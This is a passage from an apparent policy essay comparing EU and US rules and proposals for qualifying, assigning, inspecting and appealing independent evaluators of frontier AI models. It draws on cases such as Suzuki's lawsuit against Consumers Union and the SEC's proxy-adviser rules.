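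A lot therefore depends on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on a workshop about a proposed scoring system. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for, skill in evaluating models, and freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Workshop participants from 19 organisations suggested, among other things, criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office had picked the organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so many of them would presumably have to meet the requirements they were commenting on.

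The scoring system is still a proposal, and the AI Office says its views may change. Its summary of independence refers only to the developer's influence, so a rival's stake in an evaluator might not lower the score. A more awkward problem is that a very strict standard could reduce outside evaluation. Few evaluators would meet it, so a developer could more easily use the code's second exception by claiming that it found nobody suitable. The AI Office could avoid this by publishing a list of evaluators that score well enough for each type of risk, which would make the claim easy to check.

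The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either to check whether the developer complies when its documents leave this unclear or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work. These experts must be independent of every AI developer, not just the one whose model is being evaluated.

Suppose the AI Office finds that a model gives real help to hackers and that its developer has done too little about it. The Act gives the developer no separate appeal against the test result. But before the Commission restricts the model, it must normally explain its grounds and give the developer at least ten working days to respond. Before it imposes a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The developer can then go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the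 fine. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American audit regulation similarly allows court review of sanctions but not of criticism. The AI Act does slightly more than most systems to address false clearances. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and businesses that build products on the model can file complaints against its developer. Neither the panel nor the businesses have a right to a repeat evaluation.

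### Auditors of online platforms

The EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The law disqualifies an auditor in any of these situations:

- It sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or won't promise to refrain for the next 12.
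- It has audited the platform under this law for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee depends on the result.

The promise about the following 12 months is especially relevant to AI evaluators, because an auditor hoping to win a consulting contract has nearly as much reason to be lenient as one that already has it. If a similar rule covered OpenAI's pilot, Apollo couldn't sell its Watcher product to OpenAI until a year after the assessment ended.

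The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to explain what it will do, and it must justify rejecting any recommendation. It later publishes the audit report with confidential parts removed. Unlike most buyers of AI products, the public can then read both the criticism and the platform's reply.

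The platform still chooses the auditor, however, and ten years is a long time to keep one, given that America's nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors after seven. The Digital Services Act also created no body to license or inspect the auditors, many of which come from the Big Four accounting firms. Those firms' financial audits are regularly inspected, but platform audits under the Act are not. The Commission can find that a platform broke the law despite a positive audit opinion, which would embarrass the auditor, but the Act does not let the Commission fine auditors for poor work.

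### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its four layers of controls. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside party check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

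The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Companies that signed the 2026 frontier AI safety accord promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance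 and would probably benefit if the accord required accreditation, but she is right about the gaps, which any reader of the accord can confirm.

Another weakness of the accord is that it asks the outside evaluator to assess only whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends its monitoring system to catch only the crudest misbehaviour, and the system does so reliably, the evaluator could truthfully report that it is operating as intended. A useful assessment would also cover whether the controls are good enough. METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report came much closer to that and went well beyond what the accord asks for.

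The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they may end up defining "independent" themselves. The Digital Services Act's rules on fees and consulting would be a reasonable model.

A separate federal framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, covers the government's own review of frontier models. It is also voluntary, and it was confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Outsiders can hardly judge whether government testers are impartial without reading the rules the testers follow.

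### Licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act

The most detailed American text on evaluators is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June and sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft invites comments and has no legal force.

The draft would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Twice a year, each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by CAISI, the testing centre in the Department of Commerce. The organisation would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The second check would fill the gap in the White House accord.

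Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their tests and methods. CAISI would write the conflict-of-interest rules, which would have to cover disclosure of funding and checks on staff and leadership. Because the law would require independence from the whole industry, it might exclude Apollo, which sells a monitoring product, or researchers who had recently left a developer, depending on how CAISI interpreted it.

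Once a verifier started work at a developer, the draft would give it a legal right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose narrow security limits, and the verifier would have to describe any important restriction in its report. Transluce and Apollo have no rights this strong at OpenAI. The draft would also require a verifier to report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety. This duty is sensible because a model can change a week after someone assesses it.

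Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A security expert may be able to estimate how much a model helps hackers, but that estimate doesn't show how much good the model will do in medicine. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions, and an appeals panel would find it hard to say that either had made a mistake.

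The penalties for verifiers are oddly uneven. CAISI would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it found that models the verifier had approved failed to reach the acceptable level, apparently even if no competent evaluator would have noticed the problem. But the draft protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those killed or seriously injured, could sue only for wilful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. The draft bans verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines of up to $1 million a day are for developers.

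This arrangement could make verifiers too cautious, as credit rating agencies apparently became after the Dodd-Frank Act, because a single honest mistake could put a verifier out of business. There is a better case for protecting verifiers from lawsuits. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm, which discourages people from entering the field and gives insurers little basis for offering cover. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, interviewed people who sell such evaluations and who therefore have an interest in limiting their own liability. A compromise would let victims sue over gross negligence and make revocation depend on whether the verifier's work was competent.

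The draft's section on verifiers contains no appeal procedure. A verifier that lost its licence could probably rely on general American administrative law, which usually gives licence holders notice, a chance to correct the problem and access to a court. A developer that disagreed with a verifier's report could respond in its own report to CAISI. Outsiders would have trouble challenging a verifier's findings, because the reports would go to CAISI and be exempt from freedom of information requests, and CAISI would publish only summaries that combine findings from many audits.

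The draft does include a partial back-check, since CAISI could require a developer to obtain an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the developer would hire the verifier, and the section doesn't require it to hire a different one. If CAISI chose the second verifier at random, the process would be much more like the experiment in Gujarat.

### Private verifiers or government testers?

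The market for verifiers would be very small. If five developers met the draft's threshold, they would need ten audits a year in total, and a verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a different framework that also relies partly on private assessors. It suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

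That framework would require CAISI to evaluate a model before its release, but CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff to finish it in time. An underfunded government tester with no conflict of interest might do as little to restrain a developer as a friendly private one.

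Several members of Congress now favour a larger government role. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three federal proposals, none of which has become law. All three, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. Developers couldn't choose these evaluators or threaten to stop paying them. If the government blocked a model, the developer could normally challenge the decision in court. Someone who thought the government had approved a dangerous model would find it much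 harder to challenge that decision, because American courts usually require people to show that a decision harms them personally.

California legislators have proposed using private auditors and certifiers. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed in 2025. Developers covered by SB 53 have to describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to have an audit. Another bill, SB 813, originally proposed that the state license private organisations to certify models, and it would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in 2025.

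SB 813's reward for certification would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. The federal draft is better in this respect because it protects the verifier, not the developer, from lawsuits. However, it would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could include Illinois's audit requirement.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

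Most of these measures let the developer choose its evaluator. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026 would not. Congress would create a federal body with four main functions:

1. It would accredit auditors that met minimum standards, so that developers couldn't hire just anyone and call the result an audit.
2. It would collect fees from developers that opted in, and use the money to pay for audits.
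3. It would assign an accredited auditor to each audit, acting as a neutral intermediary.
4. It would provide steady funding so that new audit firms could enter the market.

The government would oversee the audit firms directly. Under this scheme, a developer that received a harsh report couldn't punish the auditor by hiring a different one the next year. A small evaluator could also get work without having connections at a large developer. This should make it easier to identify competent evaluators. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first. He told Fathom that clients currently can't tell from the outside who is equipped to do the work.

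The clearinghouse's main weakness is that the fees are optional. A developer could stay out, or leave after a report it disliked, as with the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie suggested. Developers could also commission extra audits and publicise the most favourable, which was one of the SEC's concerns about assigning credit rating agencies. Congress could make participation compulsory for the largest developers and require them to publish the assigned audit alongside any others. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the memo, may have chosen optional fees because they are easier to get through Congress.

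They base their case for private auditors partly on recent US Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which they say have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. They argue that Congress should therefore have agencies oversee private bodies rather than do all the technical work themselves. This would give individual findings some protection from politics, but it would protect the system as a whole less, because an administration that wanted lenient audits could appoint people who accredited lenient auditors. The PCAOB is exposed to political pressure for the same reason.

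### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of the research group AVERI, proposes that auditors check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential evidence. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, management and the models it uses only internally. They would also choose their own measures of success instead of accepting the developer's.

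The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and draws conclusions mostly about one particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which the paper calls on leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. The third and fourth levels aren't yet possible because the techniques don't exist.

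These levels would help prevent a common misunderstanding about what "audited" means. A customer could find out whether an outside auditor had searched for deception or had taken the developer's word. Findings would also come with conditions and would lapse automatically if those conditions stopped holding. For example, if an auditor had assumed that a certain monitor was running, its conclusion would expire when the developer switched the monitor off.

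To protect independence, the paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and requiring people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, to wait before starting certain work. The waiting period would have covered both the METR contributor who came from OpenAI and the one who discussed a job with Anthropic. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for auditors. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their auditors.

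The authors propose two ways to oversee auditors. One is an accreditation scheme with tiers and specialities, so that an expert on cyberattacks wouldn't automatically qualify to judge biological risks. The other is a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The authors also want developers, donors and insurers to fund independent checks of audit quality and to publish the results.

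That last idea is probably the most valuable, because it could start without a new law. But it would need a source of money other than developers, the first source the paper lists, because a reviewer that relied on their funds would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors it reviewed. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would be likely candidates for accreditation. Those staff have an interest in a system that requires more audits, although they also propose giving someone the power to put them out of business.

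Under the paper's proposal, a developer would get a structured chance to correct factual errors before an audit is published, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. None of the paper's eight recommended next steps is an appeals procedure. The people most likely to suffer from a false clearance would depend on the auditor of auditors to notice it.

### How the measures compare

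| Measure and status | Who qualifies? | Who assigns the evaluator? | Who inspects the evaluator? | Who may appeal? | Sanctions on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (law, main duties from December 2027) | Notified bodies independent of the developer and its rivals | Usually the developer | National authorities, and the Commission if there are doubts | An appeal must exist, but the Act doesn't specify for whom | Fines, or loss of designation |
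| AI Act, general-purpose models (law, scoring of evaluators only proposed) | Evaluators with suitable skills and independence | The developer, or the AI Office for its own evaluations | The AI Office would score them | Developers can contest fines and restrictions | A low score could make its work count for less |
| Digital Services Act (law, in use) | Auditors that meet the independence and expertise rules | The platform | No dedicated body | No appeal, but the platform can publish its reply | None specific to auditors |
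| White House accord (voluntary) | Undefined | The developer | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Verifiers with a CAISI licence | The developer | CAISI | No procedure in the draft's section on verifiers | Loss of licence, and lawsuits for wilful misconduct |
| Federation of American Scientists clearinghouse (proposal) | Accredited auditors | The clearinghouse | The government | Not among the main recommendations | Presumably loss of accreditation |
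| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Accredited auditors, by speciality | No central assignment | An "auditor of auditors" | Developers can correct factual errors | Loss of accreditation |

Lawmakers have paid much more attention to who may become an evaluator than to what happens when an evaluator gets something wrong. It makes sense to start with entry rules, because inspecting evaluators does little good if anyone can replace them with a friend. But strict entry rules didn't stop the Gujarat auditors from reporting false readings.

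The measures would also work better in combination. A legal right of access makes random assignment practical, because a developer can't turn away an evaluator it didn't choose. Congress could combine the federal draft's right of access with the clearinghouse's random assignment, and add the EU's ban on selling related services for a year before and after an audit. It would still have to decide who could demand a review of a favourable report. An inexpensive first step would be to let any qualified researcher submit evidence to CAISI and require CAISI to respond in writing.

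## Could challenge rights weaken the evaluators?

If anyone could demand a review of an evaluator's findings, developers would probably use that right the most. They know their own models, can afford good lawyers and may lose a lot of money over a bad result. An evaluator with a dozen staff could spend more time defending its reports than testing models.

Strong challenge rights have other drawbacks. Appeals take time, and a warning may be useless by the time a panel confirms it. If only accredited groups can evaluate models, small or unpopular groups may be shut out. An evaluator that has to show its evidence may spoil a secret test or reveal dangerous details. Two older disputes, one over a car and one over shareholder votes, show how serious some of these problems can be.

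### Suzuki's lawsuit over the Samurai

In 1988 Consumers Union, the American non-profit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, tested a small off-road vehicle, the Suzuki Samurai. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later described the tests in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2002). Two drivers took the Samurai through the usual emergency-steering course 37 times without tipping it. According to a former employee, the magazine's editorial director told one of the drivers, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." The technical director, who wasn't a test driver, then tried the course and tipped the car onto two wheels on his tenth run.

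Consumers Union redesigned the course with a sharper turn to reproduce that moment. The Samurai tipped repeatedly on the new course, and none of the other vehicles did. *Consumer Reports* explained the change to its readers and rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable". Samurai sales fell 73% the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bruising Tests Await Consumer Reports in Court*.

Suzuki had some fair complaints. The technical director had told reporters that the new course was "benign", which he later conceded was inaccurate. He had also said that the other vehicles got through it with a "yawn", although one of them hit cones in three of its four runs. The federal road safety regulator called the results "cause for some concern" but criticised the tests because they relied on the driver's skill and weren't repeatable. It also found that the Samurai's rollover crash record was within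 the range of most similar vehicles.

Suzuki, which had no appeals panel to go to, sued Consumers Union for $60 million in 1996 after an anniversary issue of *Consumer Reports* repeated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court reinstated it in 2002 and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2003, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004). In the July 2004 settlement, Consumers Union did not pay or retract anything, but it agreed to a statement that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", which referred to severe turns. It also promised not to mention the tests in its advertising or fundraising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

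According to unnamed insiders, Consumers Union had spent at least $10 million by September 1999 defending itself against similar lawsuits from the carmakers Suzuki and Isuzu, which had together spent more than $25 million. Suzuki's case continued for almost five more years. Legal costs that high could close a small AI evaluator even if it won the case.

The lawsuit was also a poor way to find out whether the test was right. To win, Suzuki had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Consumers Union knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The lawyers therefore argued about what the testers had been thinking. Suzuki pointed out that staff had cheered when the car tipped, while Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) notes that they had also cheered runs in which it stayed upright. After eight years, no court had decided whether the Samurai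 was more likely to roll over than its rivals.

Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for 11 dissenting judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003), thought Suzuki should have paid an independent agency to run better tests. He noted that the regulator had apparently never tested the Samurai itself and had relied on Suzuki's data. A retest in the summer of 1988 would have been far cheaper than the lawsuit, and car buyers would have learned something from it.

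Developers' wealth is therefore a reason to limit what an appeal can involve, but it isn't a good reason to have no appeals, because a rich company with nowhere else to complain can still sue. A developer and an evaluator could agree by contract to take disputes to a panel before going to court, and to limit the length of their submissions. The contract wouldn't protect the evaluator from developers that hadn't signed one, such as a developer whose model the evaluator had downloaded.

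### Letting companies answer proxy advisers

Proxy advisers, the biggest of which are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, tell pension funds and other large investors how to vote at companies' shareholder meetings. Companies have complained for years about the advisers' influence, much as an AI developer might complain about an evaluator whose opinion every customer reads.

In 2020 the SEC gave companies a limited right to respond to proxy advisers' advice. *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Rescission of Notice-and-Awareness Requirements for Proxy Advisors* (Hu and McCreery, 2024) explains that an adviser had to make its advice available to the company no later than it sent it to clients, and give clients a way to learn of the company's response before they voted. The company couldn't change or delay the advice. The SEC encouraged advisers to let companies review drafts,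 but didn't require it.

The SEC dropped both requirements two years later. Investors had told it that the rules could raise advisers' costs and make their advice slower and less independent (SEC (2022)). Business groups sued, and two appeals courts disagreed about whether the SEC had properly justified the change. The Fifth Circuit ruled in June 2024 that it had not. The court found it "wholly implausible" that the rules would delay advice, because an adviser could send its advice at the usual time and copy in the company, according to Labaton's *Investor Alert Circuit Split Emerges In Sec Proxy Advice Reform*. That September, the Sixth Circuit upheld the change.

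In July 2025 a third court, the D.C. Circuit, made the argument largely irrelevant by ruling 3–0 that the SEC had exceeded its powers in 2020. The court held that the law the SEC relied on covers people who solicit shareholders' votes, not those who only advise on them (Bloomberg Government's *SEC Proxy Advisory Firm Limits Violate Law, DC Circuit Says* (2025)). The court was interpreting one statute and didn't decide whether a right of reply is a good idea.

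The Fifth Circuit was surely right about delay. A reply that readers see alongside a finding adds little cost and causes no delay. The effect on independence is harder to judge, since an adviser that expects a public reply may soften its criticism or check its facts more carefully. Review before publication is riskier because the company can apply pressure in private. AI developers often already have this stronger right, along with a say over redactions.

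Texas went much further in June 2025. *Regulating Proxy Advisors* (Diamond, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) describes a state law that requires an adviser to supply a written economic analysis, among other things, when it opposes a company's board on a shareholder proposal. An adviser that sides with the board usually has less to do. Diamond and colleagues, who are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, expected that advisers might make fewer recommendations against Texas companies. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law against ISS and Glass Lewis.

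An evaluator would face similar pressure if it had to defend its warnings but not its clearances.

### When only developers appeal

Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 AI systems, 20 of which are dangerous. It flags 16 of the dangerous systems and 8 of the 80 safe ones. Its 12 errors are 4 false clearances and 8 false alarms.

Only developers can appeal, and all 24 whose systems are flagged do so. The panel overturns 6 of the 8 false alarms and, on average, 1.6 of the 16 correct findings. Total errors fall from 12 to 7.6, but false clearances rise from 4 to 5.6.

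The panel in this example is unbiased and competent. It corrects 75% of the mistakes it hears and wrongly reverses only 10% of the correct findings. But it never hears the 4 original false clearances, so its decisions can only increase the total number of false clearances.

Whether these appeals do more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false clearance does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm changes from 4*k* + 8 to 5.6*k* + 2. Appeals reduce it only if

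1.6*k* < 6, or *k* < 3.75.

*k* might well be that low for a test of whether a chatbot gives good tax advice, but it is surely much higher for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. For the weapons test, an appeals system open only to developers would make things worse.

The evaluator may also become more lenient. If warnings lead to weeks of argument and clearances never do, its staff have a reason to clear borderline systems. That would further increase false clearances without showing up in the appeal statistics.

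Outsiders therefore need a right to contest clearances. The table shows what this might achieve if the panel remained as accurate as before:

| Who can appeal? | False clearances | False alarms | Total errors | Cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Developers only | 5.6 | 2 | 7.6 | 24 |
| Developers, and outsiders who contest all 76 clearances | 2.6 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 100 |
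| Developers, and outsiders who contest 12 clearances, 2 of them wrong | 4.1 | 3 | 7.1 | 36 |

Contesting every clearance catches the most dangerous systems, but the panel also wrongly reverses about 7 of the 72 correct clearances. Total errors return almost to their original level, and the panel hears four times as many cases as when only developers appealed. Contesting every clearance might still be worthwhile for the most dangerous abilities, but not for most products.

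A more selective right works better. In the last row, outsiders find only half of the original false clearances and are wrong about 10 of the 12 systems they challenge. Even so, false clearances fall back to about 4, and false alarms stay far below the original 8. These challenges add 12 hearings. In 10 of them a developer has to defend a sound system, and on average one of those developers loses.

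Outsiders would need to bring evidence, such as a failed replication, a serious incident or a flaw in the published method. One panel member could reject baseless complaints within a few days. Rival developers might use the procedure to disrupt a competitor's launch, but they are also among those best able to spot a bad test. They could be allowed to submit evidence if they disclosed their interest.

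The evidence rule is a problem when everything important is confidential. An outsider may suspect that a clearance is wrong without being able to show it, so the panel would sometimes have to look at the files itself. The developer's employees often know more and could share it if they feel safe talking.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. They later posted their letter to OpenAI's safety committee.

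OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires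 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In that report, only Korbak's account ties a dismissal directly to METR.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something they shouldn't, and OpenAI needs rules about secrets. But the company hasn't said publicly what information they shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair.

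The uncertainty is a problem for evaluators because an OpenAI engineer who thinks METR has been too generous about a model now has to guess how much they can safely tell METR. A written list of what employees may share with an approved evaluator would help. So would an independent panel that could read the messages in private and decide whether an employee had acted reasonably.

### Legal protection for evaluators

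California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR belongs to neither group, so an employee who reported the same danger to it might not be covered. Legislators could extend the protection to disclosures to an approved evaluator, provided the evaluator had to keep genuine trade secrets confidential.

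Outside testers face different risks. Some developers' terms of use restrict adversarial testing that exposes dangerous behaviour, and a researcher who does it anyway could lose their account or face legal threats. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators also be protected from lawsuits.

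A promise from a developer is easy to obtain, but the developer can easily withdraw it or interpret it narrowly. A law would be more dependable, though it would have to define good faith. A sensible definition would cover testers who honestly try to find the truth, limit the harm their tests could do and correct errors they learn about. It should exclude anyone who knowingly publishes a false result.

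Protection is also of little use if an evaluator needs years of litigation to get it. Consumers Union had the demanding actual-malice standard on its side and still spent millions. Many American states have laws that let judges quickly dismiss weak lawsuits over public speech and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs. Evaluators would benefit from similar rules nationwide.

Limiting legal protection to accredited groups is risky. The draft Great American AI Act would do this by shielding licensed verifiers. Consumers Union didn't need anyone's permission to test cars, but a small AI evaluator might not be able to afford a licence, and a hostile official could refuse one to a group that had embarrassed the government.

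Governments could avoid most of this by requiring accreditation only for evaluations that a law relies on, such as a mandatory audit. Anyone else could still test models and publish the results, with the same protection for work done in good faith. Small groups could earn accreditation in one speciality by doing well on a proficiency test, which is cheaper than building a compliance department. Any group that was refused would need to be given written reasons and a way to appeal.

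### Which safeguards would help?

Most kinds of abuse have a plausible remedy, but each remedy has side effects:

| Safeguard | Abuse it discourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | Dragging out a dispute until after a launch | The panel may miss something in a complicated case |
| Findings stand during appeal | Appealing only to delay a warning | A developer with a safe model suffers until it wins |
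| Published reasons | Private lobbying, and panels that favour one side | Writing them takes time, and some details must stay secret |
| The loser pays | Pointless appeals | Researchers may be afraid to bring good ones |
| Confidential review panels | Using an appeal to obtain secret tests | The public has to trust the panel |

Leaving a finding in force during an appeal probably does the most to deter developers from filing pointless appeals. Suppose a warning costs a developer $5 million a week in lost sales, and an appeal takes four weeks. A hopeless appeal would gain the developer $20 million if it suspended the warning, but nothing if the warning stayed in force. American nuclear safety grades normally stand during an operator's appeal for much the same reason.

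Making the loser pay would achieve less. If winning were worth $20 million to a developer and the loser had to pay both sides' costs, $400,000 in total, an appeal would be worth bringing with a 2% chance of success. The risk of owing $400,000 would deter almost any university researcher, who has nothing to gain financially. It would be better for developers to pay when they lose and for outsiders to pay only if they acted in bad faith. Evaluators would also need their costs covered when they win, or defending a finding could still bankrupt them.

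Clearances need a different rule about what stays in force during an appeal. If an outsider produces strong evidence that a model on sale is dangerous, waiting for the full appeal could expose people to serious harm. The panel should be able to suspend the clearance briefly, but only when the danger is grave, because rivals could otherwise bring challenges just to get a competitor's clearance suspended.

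Short deadlines would suit AI better than the 75 days the SEC has to decide an audit firm's case. A panel could allow two weeks to file an appeal and four to decide it, and longer only if a large test had to be repeated. If the panel missed its deadline, the warning should remain in force. Otherwise a developer could win by submitting more documents than the panel had time to read.

A developer could appeal partly to see the questions on a secret test and then train its next model on them. To limit this, the panel could examine the full test but show the developer only a few disputed questions, which the evaluator would then retire. If the developer lost the appeal, it could pay for replacement questions. The panel would share details of how to build a weapon or defeat a safeguard only with the few experts it needed.

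A panel can leave such details out of its published reasons and still state what went wrong and whether the finding changed. It should also publish how many warnings and clearances people contested and how many of each it overturned. If it overturned 30 warnings but no clearances, someone should check whether outsiders were able to bring a case at all, though the imbalance alone wouldn't prove bias.
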